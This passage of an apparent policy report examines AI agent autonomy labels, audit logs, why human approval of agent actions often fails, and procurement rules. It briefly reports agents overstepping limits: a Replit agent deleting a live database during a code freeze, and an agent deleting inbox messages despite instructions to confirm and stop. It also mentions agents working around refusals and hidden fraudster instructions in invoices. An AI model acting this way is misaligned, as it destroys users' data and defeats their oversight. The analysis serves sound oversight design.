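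Tesla had sued four days earlier to overturn the ruling. It argues that nobody could buy or use the features without being told repeatedly that they don't make the car autonomous, and that the DMV presented no consumer witnesses (KFI AM 640, *Tesla Sues California DMV Over Self-Driving Ad Dispute*, 2026). The complaint about witnesses is reasonable, because customers could have described what they believed. The disclaimers are a weaker defence, because Tesla needed them partly to correct the impression given by its own names for the features.

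The state got the names changed, but only nearly five years after the advertisements began, and without stopping sales. A company could reasonably decide that a misleading name is worth the risk.

Private lawsuits have been slow as well. On 16 October 2026, a federal appeals court threw out an order that had let thousands of Californian Tesla buyers sue as a group over self-driving claims. The judges said what each buyer had seen raised too many individual questions, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). They didn't decide whether the claims were false. The drivers have asked the full court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*. The council could more easily prove what it saw if it kept the seller's written offer and made it part of the contract.

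In Britain, section 78 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government list terms that sellers may use only for vehicles the state has authorised or listed as automated. Using a listed term for any other vehicle is an offence, but the offence had no effect until ministers chose the terms, according to Morgan Lewis' *New Restrictions on Advertising Self-Driving Vehicles in the UK* (2026). The draft of the UK government's *The Automated Vehicles (Marketing Restrictions) Regulations 2026* (2026) lists eight, including "autonomous", "driverless", "self-driving" and "drive itself". Ministers laid the regulations before Parliament in July 2026, and they take effect on 7 January 2027, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime*.

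A list of reserved words makes enforcement simpler, because a prosecutor can concentrate on whether the seller used one for an unauthorised car. But sellers can use other words, such as "Autopilot" or "Level 2+", which aren't among the eight. Section 79 of the Act is meant to cover these cases. According to the advertising regulator ASA's summary, it applies to marketing that is likely to confuse users into thinking that an unauthorised vehicle can travel autonomously.

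Reserving words for authorised AI agents would be hard because there is no list of such agents, whereas Britain can check a car against a list of authorised vehicles. A rule like section 79 would transfer more easily, because an authority could compare the impression an advertisement gives with what the agent does, without first settling on a scale. Neither kind of marketing law would have stopped Uber or Tesla from telling a regulator that its cars were less autonomous than they sounded.

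### Rating what the agent does

Rating an agent by what it does, rather than by what the seller designed it to do, makes its level harder to exaggerate or understate. The Agent Incident Registry already labels agents by what they did in an incident. The council could rate its agent this way before anything goes wrong by asking for a log of a month's payments that shows who approved each one, when, and who that person works for. It might learn that council staff approved 6% of payments, the seller's employees approved another 10%, and nobody approved the rest.

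The log has to record the time of each approval. If a clerk uses the "approve all" button, a count of approvals would show that a person approved every payment, but the times would show 20 approvals in the same second.

Regulators are interested in such records too. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said in September 2026 that companies are responsible for what their agents do and that "audit trails tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, treats this as a de facto federal standard for detailed logs. That seems premature for a conference remark, but a seller that keeps no logs would have trouble defending its claims.

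Logs show only what has already happened, so someone also needs to test the agent, preferably without warning. The council's internal auditor could submit a dummy invoice for $10,001 on a random day each quarter. This would catch a change by the seller or a threshold the finance manager had raised without telling anyone. The auditor should run the test rather than the project team, which has a reason to want the agent to pass.

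A certifier could test the configurations of more customers. Suppose a seller gives one customer in ten a looser configuration than the certified one. If the certifier checks n customers at random, the chance of finding at least one looser configuration is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, or about 65% for ten customers and 90% for 22. The certifier must choose the customers, because a seller would suggest those who have the certified configuration.

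The size of the penalty matters as much as the chance of detection. If a seller saves $200,000 in validation costs by understating a level and has a 5% chance of being caught, the penalty must be $4 million for the expected penalty to equal the saving. Air AI's settlement suggests that many small sellers couldn't pay that much. A buyer can avoid having to collect a penalty by holding back part of the price until the agent passes its tests.

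### Contracts and regulators

The council can get much of this protection by contract. It can replace the level with a specific promise, such as "no payment above $10,000 leaves the account until a council employee approves it". It can also require access to logs, permission for unannounced tests, notice before the seller changes a setting, and disclosure of any people who help the agent. The promise should cover all the connected agents together, so that the seller can't avoid it by splitting the product.

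Some remedies need a regulator, because a buyer can inspect only its own installation and can't find out whether other customers received a different one. Nor can it force a seller to report incidents at other customers' sites or withdraw a misleading advertisement. Many public bodies also get AI through free accounts or small card purchases, where they accept the seller's standard terms without a real chance to negotiate. A law against misdescription could still protect them.

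A finance manager may describe the agent as low-risk to get it through internal review. Contracts and marketing laws don't cover this, so the council itself has to have someone outside the project check the agent's permissions and approval settings before it goes live and whenever they change.

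## Human approval and false comfort

Even an accurate label can mislead the council. Suppose the seller describes the invoice agent as level 4, where the user is an approver, and a clerk does approve every payment. The council learns from the label only that the agent waits for an answer. To prevent a loss, the clerk still has to notice that a payment looks odd, understand what the agent is about to do, correctly judge that it is wrong, and refuse before the money leaves.

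A wrong payment gets through if any one of these steps fails. If each step worked 90% of the time, independently of the others, the clerk would stop about 66% of the errors (0.9⁴). To stop 80%, the clerk would have to succeed nearly 95% of the time at every step.

### Noticing a bad payment

Wrong payments are hard to notice because they are rare. In the earlier invented example, the agent makes 5,000 payments a year and gets 25 wrong, so the clerk sees about 20 payments per working day, and about one payment every two weeks is wrong. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) explains that organisations use an AI system only if it is very good at its task, which makes its remaining errors hard for an overseer to detect.

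Human-factors researchers call the resulting lack of attention complacency. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experiments on it in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They found that it occurs when people do several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. A clerk who only checked payments might stay alert, but most clerks also answer the phone and chase missing purchase orders. Both experts and novices become complacent, and simple practice doesn't overcome it, so hiring a more experienced clerk might not help much.

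A related problem is approval fatigue, in which people who get many requests stop reading them closely. Claude Code users approve 93% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, though. Only 0.5% of the invoice agent's payments are wrong, so a clerk who made no mistakes would approve 99.5% of them.

Following the same reviewers over time is more informative. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. The average number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between people's earliest and latest reviews. Over the same months, approval rates for human-written code in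 the same projects fell, so the reviewers weren't just becoming more lenient in general.

Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this best, but they had no direct measure of code quality and can't rule out that the agents improved. They treat the drop in comments as a sign of less effort, which seems premature because reviewers would also write fewer comments if they found fewer faults. Even in the most experienced tenth of reviews, the approval rate was only 42%, so approval was far from automatic.

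Interviews support the fatigue explanation more directly. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they gave up on reviewing requests because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. If a seller cites thousands of approvals as evidence that customers trust its agent, those approvals may have come from people who were too tired to review the requests.

### Understanding the request

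A clerk who reads every approval request may still lack the information to judge it. Suppose an agent changes Harper Building Supplies' bank details after receiving an email. The clerk's screen then shows "Pay Harper Building Supplies $8,400?" with an invoice attached. If the screen doesn't show the change, even a careful clerk will probably approve the payment.

Human approval can also fail with coding agents. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling people's files and finds that missing or inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a user might approve a routine-looking request to run a setup script without knowing what code the script contained.

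*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that an approver must also keep track of the agent's plan, current state and past actions while assessing each decision as an expert would. Most interfaces aren't built for this. The council's clerk might need to know that the agent paid a similar Harper invoice three weeks ago, which the current request wouldn't mention.

Training helps only partly, at least for drivers. In a study reported in IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019), 80 volunteers watched videos filmed from behind the wheel of a Mercedes with partial automation. Half first got a short introduction to the dashboard icons. The training helped people recognise when lane centring was inactive, but they often couldn't explain why it was. With or without training, most struggled to understand what was happening when the system hadn't yet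 detected a car ahead.

### Judging whether to allow it

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports the best recent experiment on approval. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The agent attempted 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

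| How the agent got permission | People | Requests per person | Out-of-scope actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user approved every action | 34 | 18.0 | 60% |
| A model decided which actions needed the user's approval | 44 | 10.0 | 54% |
| The user set rules beforehand | 35 | 10.9 | 40% |

People who had to approve every action still allowed 40% of the actions nobody had asked for. They spent about eight seconds on each decision. The 40% falls to about a third without one harmless action, a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 people allowed. Twelve of the 34 let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet.

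Fatigue alone doesn't easily explain the third row of the table. People who set their own rules got far fewer requests, so they should have judged each one more carefully, but they approved two-thirds of the out-of-scope actions they saw. They had chosen "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel they had already dealt with the risk, though Yan's data can't establish this. Yan also added participants to this group after the initial random assignment, and participants' own rules determined which requests they saw.

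Participants reported feeling in control under all three designs, even though some designs protected them more than others. However, none of them could lose real money or files, and some may have approved the $12 travel insurance because they thought it was a good idea. A finance clerk with a written payment policy should do better.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, found a similar gap between confidence and performance among programmers. Their 36 participants worked with a coding agent that sometimes wrote correct code, sometimes code that visibly failed its tests, and sometimes faulty code that passed them. Participants readily caught the visible failures. They often missed the faults that passed the tests, while feeling highly confident, because they ran generic checks that couldn't have revealed the fault or misread evidence that did. In earlier interviews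 for the same project, one user said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

A forged invoice is a silent failure because a competent fraudster makes sure that it names a real supplier, shows a plausible amount and matches the purchase order. A clerk could check the arithmetic on every invoice and still miss every forgery.

These experiments used code and made-up errands, not invoices. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes most research on overseeing AI for being conceptual or using artificial checking tasks. The 40% in Yan's experiment therefore can't be used to estimate how much the council's clerk would miss, but it is a good reason not to assume the clerk would miss almost nothing.

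### Refusing in time

Human reviewers need to reach the right judgment in time for it to matter. Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, points out in Hindi's *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?* (2025) that overseers often have many cases to review on a tight schedule. If a clerk has 30 invoices waiting at 3:40 p.m. and the bank's cut-off is 4 p.m., the clerk has 40 seconds for each, which is not enough time to phone a supplier and confirm new bank details.

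Review queues can also grow as people get used to an agent. In Yu and colleagues' data, the median time between a submission and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Most of the extra time was probably waiting, not careful reading. A long wait is just annoying for code, but when invoices are delayed, suppliers complain and a manager is tempted to raise the approval threshold.

A refusal may not be final, either. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to look for another way when someone denies a request. The council's original plan required approval only for payments above $10,000, so an agent that was refused a $12,000 payment might try two payments of $6,000. It could do this without malice, since paying in instalments is a normal way to settle a bill.

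### The Replit deletion

According to Kumar and colleagues, the Replit agent that reportedly deleted a live database in July 2025 did so during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software. The user seems to have treated the repeated instructions not to change anything as a limit on what the agent could do.

But an instruction is only text that the agent reads along with everything else, and the agent still had permission to delete the data. A limit is outside the agent and blocks the command whatever the agent decides. One example is a database account that can read records but can't delete them. With that account, the agent couldn't have deleted the data even if it had ignored every instruction.

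Yan describes another case, in which a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting". It began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and didn't stop when she told it to. A rater who read her instructions might have put the agent at level 4, because they included an approval step.

The council should therefore ask how its approval rule is enforced. If the rule is only a sentence in the agent's instructions, the agent may follow it many times and then ignore it when an invoice is unusual or contains hidden instructions from a fraudster. Submitting one test invoice wouldn't reveal this weakness, because the agent would probably follow the rule that time too. A better test is to check whether the agent's bank credentials alone can release a payment. If they can, the approval step depends on the agent following its instructions.

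### Taking over when the agent breaks down

Approving payments also leaves the clerk poorly prepared for the day the agent stops working. The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues of 18 experiments that compared lower and higher degrees of automation. Most participants were students doing simulated work, such as monitoring a process.

The meta-analysis used Kendall's tau, which measures how closely two rankings agree, from −1 to 1. People performed better in routine work with more automation (average tau 0.51). When the automation failed completely and they had to do the task by hand, those who had used more automation did worse (average tau −0.34). People also tended to lose track of the situation as automation increased, though results were inconsistent across studies.

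The trade-off was sharpest when the machine went from analysing information to choosing an action. In six experiments on this change, tau averaged 0.68 for routine work and −0.90 for recovery. The second average calls for caution because it comes from only a handful of experiments. Tau also measures how consistent a ranking is, so it doesn't show how much worse people did.

Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that findings like these can predict performance in any reasonably complex system, because complex systems behave in ways that simple ones don't. That is a good reason not to apply the exact numbers to a finance department, but the mechanism is plausible there too. A clerk stays in practice when an agent matches invoices to orders and leaves the decision to the clerk. If the agent also makes the decision and asks for a click, the clerk may be slow and out of practice when the system fails in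 the last week of the financial year.

### Green's case against relying on overseers

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 such policies and identifies two flaws. The first is that people mostly can't provide the oversight the policies expect. As a result, the policies have a second flaw. Because a person is nominally in charge, an agency can adopt a faulty or controversial system without fixing it, and both the agency and the seller can avoid responsibility when the system causes harm. Green concludes that these policies give a false sense of security.

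Green would move the main safeguard from the individual overseer to the institution. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would review that case before the agency could go ahead. The Berkman Klein Center's *The False Comfort of Human Oversight as an Antidote to A.I. Harm* (2021) summarises a co-authored op-ed that extends the warning to companies and applies it even to "meaningful" human involvement.

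People do sometimes catch errors. Green acknowledges evidence of this from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff overrode mistaken scores from a risk tool. The staff had information about the families that didn't depend on the scores, which may be why they could tell the scores were wrong.

The value of human approval also depends on what the overseer has to judge. Many controversial government algorithms make predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and nobody can check a prediction when it is made. A clerk approving an invoice, however, can phone the supplier to check the bank account number. The first flaw Green identifies should therefore be less serious for invoices than for bail decisions, if the clerk has time to call.

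A third reply is that a review before adoption can't stop a forged invoice that arrives eight months later, so a person or a system has to check individual payments. This is more an addition to Green's proposal than an objection, since Green would allow human oversight that is supported by evidence.

The second flaw is more dangerous for the council. A finance director might sign off on the agent's access to the bank because "a clerk approves everything", and nobody would then ask whether the agent needs permission to edit bank details. After a loss, the seller and the director could both point out that the clerk clicked "approve".

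### What people infer from a name

Reasonable evidence suggests that the name of an automated system changes what people think they can safely do with it. *What's in a name?* reports a 2018 telephone survey of 2,005 US drivers by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). The sample was nationally representative, and the survey covered five Level 2 systems, all of which required the driver to stay attentive. Each driver answered questions about two of the five names, picked at random. The interviewers didn't mention the car brands or describe what the systems did.

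In a survey about five names for driver-assistance systems, 48% of respondents said it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using "Autopilot". No more than 33% said the same for any of the other names, which were "Traffic Jam Assist", "Super Cruise", "Driving Assistant Plus" and "ProPilot Assist". Six per cent thought a nap would be fine with "Autopilot", compared with 3% for the others. "Autopilot" had the highest percentage for every behaviour in the survey.

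Tesla told Digital Trends that the survey didn't represent the views of Tesla owners. That's fair, because few of the surveyed drivers had used such a system, and owners learn about it by using it as well as from its name. But a council buying its first agent is more like the surveyed drivers than like experienced owners.

Names are only part of the explanation. In a later survey of people who used these systems, Super Cruise users were the most likely to consider an otherwise unsafe activity safe with the system on, more so than Autopilot users. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* suggests that design and marketing contributed, including television advertisements in which Super Cruise drivers clapped along to a song. Differences between the groups of owners may also have contributed.

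No published experiment seems to have tested how an autonomy level changes a buyer's judgment of an AI agent. Researchers could easily run one by giving procurement officers the same product description, adding "level 4: the user approves" for a random half, and asking everyone how much testing they would require before purchase. Until somebody does this, the idea that the word "approver" reassures people is only a reasonable guess. The word could instead prompt a careful buyer to ask who the approver is.

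### The same label with four times the loss

In the earlier calculation, the clerk stopped 80% of the agent's errors and the council lost $50,000 a year. If the clerk stops only 20%, 20 of the 25 wrong payments get through and the loss is $200,000. The agent and its level 4 label are the same, and every payment still needs the clerk's approval.

Even poor approval might be worth paying for. Without a clerk, the loss would be $250,000 a year, so a clerk who stops 20% of the errors saves $50,000. At five minutes per payment and $40 an hour, the checking costs about $17,000.

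The harm comes from believing the wrong figure. Suppose a service that verifies suppliers' bank accounts costs $30,000 a year and would halve the remaining loss. A council that thinks it is losing $50,000 a year would expect to save $25,000 and would sensibly decline. If it is really losing $200,000, the service would save $100,000, so the council's misplaced confidence in the clerk costs it $70,000 a year.

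### When approval works

Approval works best when there are few requests and each one matters. The council might have two changes of bank details a week and a hundred payments. A clerk could phone the supplier about every change, using a number that was on file before the request arrived. That would prevent more fraud than checking each invoice again, and it would take perhaps 20 minutes a week.

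The clerk also needs evidence that doesn't come from the agent. If the agent misreads an invoice and the clerk reads only the agent's summary, the clerk will repeat the mistake. Software can make some silent errors visible, and people in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment readily caught visible errors. For instance, the payment screen could show a warning whenever an account number differs from the one the council last paid. The warnings would have to be rare, because people attend less to repeated ones, according to the review of earlier research in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026).

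The clerk has to be able to refuse in practice. The bank, not the agent, should enforce the approval, and the clerk should be able to hold a payment overnight without having to justify the delay to a manager. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission requests should show whether an action can be undone. A clerk with 20 requests could then spend most of the time on the three for actions that can't be.

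There is some evidence that people and agents can work well together under the right conditions. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites work by Shao and colleagues in which collaboration with a person improved an agent's performance. People can also supply context the agent lacks, such as the fact that a supplier went out of business last month.

Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and auditing anyone who approves a long run of submissions without a refusal. Rotation seems sensible, although they didn't test it. Auditing long runs would work less well for the council. If one payment in 200 contains an error, a perfect clerk would often approve a hundred in a row, so the audits would mostly flag clerks who were checking properly.

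Measuring what share of errors the clerk stops would be more useful. An auditor could plant ten bad invoices among the real ones over a few months, with the bank ready to block payment. They should resemble real fraud, with plausible amounts and slightly altered account details. A clerk who stops 80% of errors would almost certainly catch at least five of the ten, while one who stops 20% would have only about a 3% chance. Ten invoices are too few for a precise estimate, but enough to distinguish a $50,000 problem from a $200,000 one.

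## What procurement rules now ask sellers to disclose

The main government rules for buying AI don't require sellers to state an autonomy level. They call for access to run tests, documents about the model, notice of some changes, and promises about data. Officials wrote most of these rules with chatbots and prediction tools in mind, so a seller can often comply without telling the buyer what an agent is allowed to do.

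The strictest American rules cover federal agencies and don't bind a city council. The council could still copy their wording into its own contract.

### The federal memo on buying AI

*Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025) sets rules federal agencies follow when they buy AI. This memo, M-25-22, comes from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies are run. It covers contracts from solicitations issued on or after 30 September 2025, and later renewals of older contracts.

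Most of its duties fall on the agency, which passes them to the seller through the contract. Before choosing a product, the agency must test the offers "to the greatest extent practicable". The contract must also let the agency keep testing, for example every quarter, and the seller must provide the access and time. For independent tests, the agency must use its own data, which should resemble the real work and be hidden from the seller. The council could use a few hundred of its old invoices, including the handwritten ones from local builders.

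An agency may let the seller do the testing instead, but then the results must be detailed enough for someone else to verify or reproduce them, if practicable. The unexplained accuracy figures in the FactSheet study wouldn't meet that standard.

The memo is weaker on updates. It says only that agencies should "consider" requiring notice before a seller adds new AI features. It encourages but doesn't require agencies to insist that a new version meet performance standards before it goes live.

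The memo's main category is "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is the primary basis for decisions with a significant effect on things like civil rights, housing, safety or critical infrastructure. It doesn't use autonomy levels. A tool that only recommends which families should lose housing aid would be high-impact if officials mostly followed its recommendations, even though it would rank near the bottom of any autonomy scale. An agent that pays invoices unattended probably wouldn't be high-impact unless the sums were large enough to count as a strategic resource.

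Sellers have to supply more documentation for high-impact uses, including enough for the agency to complete an impact assessment. The high-impact category is a sensible way to protect the public, but it does less to protect the buyer's own money, which is the main thing the invoice agent puts at risk.

The memo might not cover some agents, because it exempts common commercial products with embedded AI, such as a word processor that corrects grammar. If a seller added a payment agent to widely used accounting software, the agency would have to decide whether the software still had substantial purposes other than AI.

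M-25-22 sets no penalty for a false answer, so the government would have to rely on the contract and on general laws such as the False Claims Act. Under that act, a company that knowingly makes a false claim for payment can owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties. The false statement must have mattered to the payment, which is easier to show if the statement is a term of the contract than if it was made in a sales meeting.

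A later OMB memo, from December 2025, requires sellers of language models to give agencies enough information to judge whether the model follows the administration's "Unbiased AI Principles", according to Fox Rothschild's *New OMB Memo Imposes Detailed New Disclosure Requirement on Government Contractors* (2025). Those principles concern whether a model's answers are truthful and politically neutral, so a model could follow them and still take a harmful action, such as paying a forged invoice.

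### GSA's clause is now in force

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that the rest of the federal government can use, so its standard terms apply to many sellers. In June 2026 it published the second draft of a clause on large language models, GSAR 552.239-7001, and asked for comments by 3 August (GSA, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology*, 2026). GSA issued the final wording around the end of September, and Robles (2026), in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*, gives 19 October as the effective date. GSA adopted the clause as a deviation from its own regulations, so it is policy until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking.

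The clause explicitly covers "agentic systems", according to the law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. But it applies when a product handles government data and has a language model as a material feature, regardless of how autonomously the product acts. A chatbot that summarises letters and an agent that pays suppliers are covered on the same basis.

A seller has 72 hours to tell the contracting officer about a material violation of the clause. It must collect attestations from subcontractors that handle government data and document how it vetted them. If compliance depends on how the buyer configures the model, the seller must also provide configuration guidance and documentation. These could be useful for an agent, because its risk depends so much on its settings.

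The disclosure duty most relevant to an agent's autonomy covers changes to the product. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the seller has seven calendar days to disclose a material change that materially increases bias, weakens "safety guardrails or behavioral constraints", or makes the outputs worse. Switching off the invoice agent's approvals by default would arguably weaken a behavioural constraint, but the seller could reply that the approval step belongs to the payment software, not the language model. The seller could also argue that a new tool for editing bank details adds a feature without weakening any guardrail or constraint.

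Seven days is also a long time for an agent that makes about 20 payments per working day, because it could make around 100 before the notice arrived. And the clause doesn't cover changes the buyer makes, such as raising the approval threshold.

The government can check some of this itself by running automated assessments of the model for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors it chooses. It can also suspend use at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the seller fixed the problem. If the government terminates for cause, the seller is liable for the cost of removing the system up to at most 25% of the order, or $100,000 on a $400,000 order.

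According to the Wiley alert, the clause overrides conflicting terms of service, including the "click-wrap" terms a user accepts by pressing a button. This provision would be particularly useful to cities. They could adopt a similar rule for free accounts and small purchases, but a seller that doesn't need a city's business might refuse to sell.

### What contractors object to

The first draft, from early 2026, was much broader. It would have let the government use a contractor's AI system for "any lawful Government purpose" and banned foreign AI components, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026), which represents companies that sell to the government, warned that burdensome requirements could drive sellers out of the market and leave the government "less, not more, secure".

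GSA dropped or softened both provisions in June, but the complaints continued. PSC (2026), a trade association for government contractors, welcomed several changes and asked for a phased timetable and lower compliance costs. It also said some of the duties to pass terms down the supply chain were unworkable for developers of open-weight models. Anyone can download such a model, so its developer may have no contract with the seller and no reason to sign one. Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the rule.

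GSA met part of this objection in the final version, which passes duties only to subcontractors that handle government data, a change Nvidia had requested over the summer. GSA said it wanted to cut duplicated compliance work and make the clause commercially workable while still protecting government data. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, called the final version a significant improvement (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, still thinks parts of it could keep technology companies away from government work.

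The June draft exempted source code, model weights and trade secrets from disclosure. That seems fair, because model weights are valuable and many sellers of agents don't have them.

The same argument is much weaker for the facts a buyer most needs about an agent. A competitor with a trial account could already learn that a product can edit bank details, or that approvals are off by default, so disclosing this reveals no secrets. The seller also knows these facts because they describe its own product, not another company's model. Most of the debate over the GSA clause has been about data ownership, foreign components and ideological bias, and contractors may have had less reason to resist a plain list of permissions.

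### How federal buyers have fared

*Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by Congress's auditor, the GAO, reviews 13 AI purchases by four departments and agencies, along with 44 related contracts and agreements. Officials at those four and at the Department of Commerce described similar problems, including a shortage of experts, unclear requirements and difficulty with testing.

Several of the 13 purchases went wrong because the contract left something out. Officials running Maven, a military system that finds possible targets in images, wanted it quickly, so they began without well-defined requirements and then couldn't hold sellers to weekly deliverables. The disaster agency FEMA used an existing contract to get a planning tool on time, but that contract didn't let it require the seller to test the tool after the award. GSA acquired a chatbot it hadn't asked for because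 the seller of its maintenance software offered one as an extra.

FEMA also learned that a model for assessing storm damage did not reliably distinguish types of dwelling. The agency told the seller about the problem but kept no record of it for other federal buyers, and it renewed the service for 12 months. Officials have since retired both FEMA systems.

The GAO mainly found that none of the four agencies systematically collected lessons like these. It recommended that each one start, and all four agreed. The recommendation is modest, but officials at every agency had said they were working out on their own how to buy AI and would welcome contract terms that someone had already vetted. M-25-22 plans an online collection of such terms, but only the executive branch will have access, so the city council couldn't read it.

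The GAO chose the report's 13 cases for variety and doesn't claim that they represent all federal purchases. The contracts date from September 2018 to February 2025, before M-25-22 existed, so they can't show whether the memo works. Because the systems mostly analyse images, flag anomalies or answer questions, the cases also can't show how an agency would cope with software that spends money.

The memo's testing requirement will be hard to meet. Officials at NIST, the standards agency, told the GAO that well-defined, universal tests for AI don't exist yet because the products vary so much. GSA has the most practical answer so far. For its chatbot platform, USAi, it repeatedly runs the leading models through the same tests, partly to see whether a new version justifies a higher price.

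### Europe's law and its model clauses

The EU's AI Act uses the phrase "varying levels of autonomy" in its definition of an AI system but does not define the levels. Under the Act, human oversight of a high-risk system should suit the system's risks, level of autonomy and context. A seller therefore has to consider autonomy but does not have to report it as a number.

As with M-25-22, the heaviest duties depend on what the AI is used for. The high-risk list includes hiring, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits, but not paying suppliers.

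The EU AI Act requires the seller of a high-risk system to provide instructions for use that cover the system's purpose, tested accuracy, known risks, human oversight measures, maintenance and updates, and how to collect and read the logs. The buyer, which the Act calls the deployer, must follow the instructions, assign oversight to people with the right training and authority, monitor the system, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. The instructions would probably include an agent's permissions, but the Act doesn't require a list of them.

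For most items on the high-risk list, the seller assesses its own compliance before the sale, and authorities can investigate later. A company that breaks the main duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum fine for giving authorities false information is €7.5 million or 1%. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them for the listed uses until as late as December 2027.

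A public buyer can get similar information sooner by requiring it in the contract. The EU's model contractual clauses for AI, which a network of procurement specialists updated in March 2025, come in a full version for high-risk systems and a light version for other systems. They grew out of terms that the city of Amsterdam wrote in 2018. Under the full version, the seller promises the buyer to meet the Act's requirements on documentation, logging and oversight, and the buyer gets a right to audit. If the seller breaks a promise, the buyer can use the usual contract remedies without waiting for a regulator.

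The clauses are voluntary and leave price, liability and intellectual property to the rest of the contract. A European council buying an invoice agent would probably start from the light version, then have to add its own terms on payment limits and changes of bank details.

### Australia, Singapore and NIST

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency also publishes model clauses. Some require sellers that use AI while providing a service to tell the buyer and get its approval. Others cover AI systems that a seller builds for the government, and deal with matters such as testing, oversight and records. The council would want sellers to disclose hidden AI and also hidden human workers, which restaurants and investors needed to know about in the Presto case.

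The guidance that best fits agents is Singapore's governance framework for agentic AI, which the Infocomm Media Development Authority published in January 2026 for organisations that deploy agents. Under the framework, organisations should assess an agent's risk before deployment and limit that risk by restricting the agent's tools, permissions and access to data. People should approve actions that are high-stakes or hard to reverse, and the organisation should check that this approval remains effective, since reviewers can come to trust the agent too much.

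In Singapore's framework, autonomy is one risk factor alongside reversibility, access to sensitive data, and whether the agent can change records or only read them. ARC combines similar factors. Singapore's framework is voluntary and written mainly for the organisation using the agent, so it doesn't require sellers to answer buyers' questions.

NIST has also started work on agents, but none of the resulting documents specifies what a seller should disclose. In early 2026 it asked for information about securing agents, launched an initiative on agent standards, and published a concept paper on how to identify an agent and control what it may access. Unlike NIST's earlier ALFUS scale, this work begins with identity and authorisation, which are much closer to what the council needs to know.

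### The instruments side by side

| Instrument | What the seller provides | When | Who checks | If it is false | Facts specific to agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-25-22 (US agencies) | Access for tests, its own test procedures, and more documents for high-impact uses | Before the award and during the contract | The agency, or the seller with reproducible results | Contract remedies, False Claims Act | Notice of new features, if the agency asks; nothing on permissions or approval steps |
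| GSA clause (US agencies) | Notice of violations and harmful changes, subcontractor attestations, set-up guidance | 72 hours for violations, seven days for changes | The contracting officer, with the government's own assessments | Suspension, termination, False Claims Act | Updates that weaken behavioural constraints |
| EU AI Act (high-risk uses) | Instructions for use | With the product | Usually the seller, then the authorities | Fines | Oversight measures, logs and updates |
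| EU model clauses (voluntary) | Documentation, in more detail for high-risk uses | As the contract sets | The buyer, through audits | Contract remedies | Oversight measures and logs |
| Australian model clauses | Notice of AI use, and test and other records for systems it builds | Before using AI, then during the contract | The buyer | Contract remedies | Oversight and records |
| Singapore's framework (voluntary) | Nothing compulsory | Not applicable | The organisation using the agent | No penalty of its own | Permissions, approval steps, logs and monitoring |

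Singapore's instrument has the fullest entry in the last column but is the least binding. A council that wanted enforceable answers about permissions and approval steps would have to put Singapore's questions in a contract with American or European testing and audit rights.

### What private buyers rely on

Private companies don't have to follow most of these rules when they buy an agent. Many ask for a SOC 2 report or an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate instead. Some public agencies in Kuehnert and colleagues' study also used these documents as shortcuts.

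For a SOC 2 report, an independent accountant examines a company's controls. The report always covers security, and the company can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months. Processing integrity is the most relevant category for invoices because it concerns whether processing is complete, accurate and authorised, but a seller can advertise a SOC 2 report that leaves it out.

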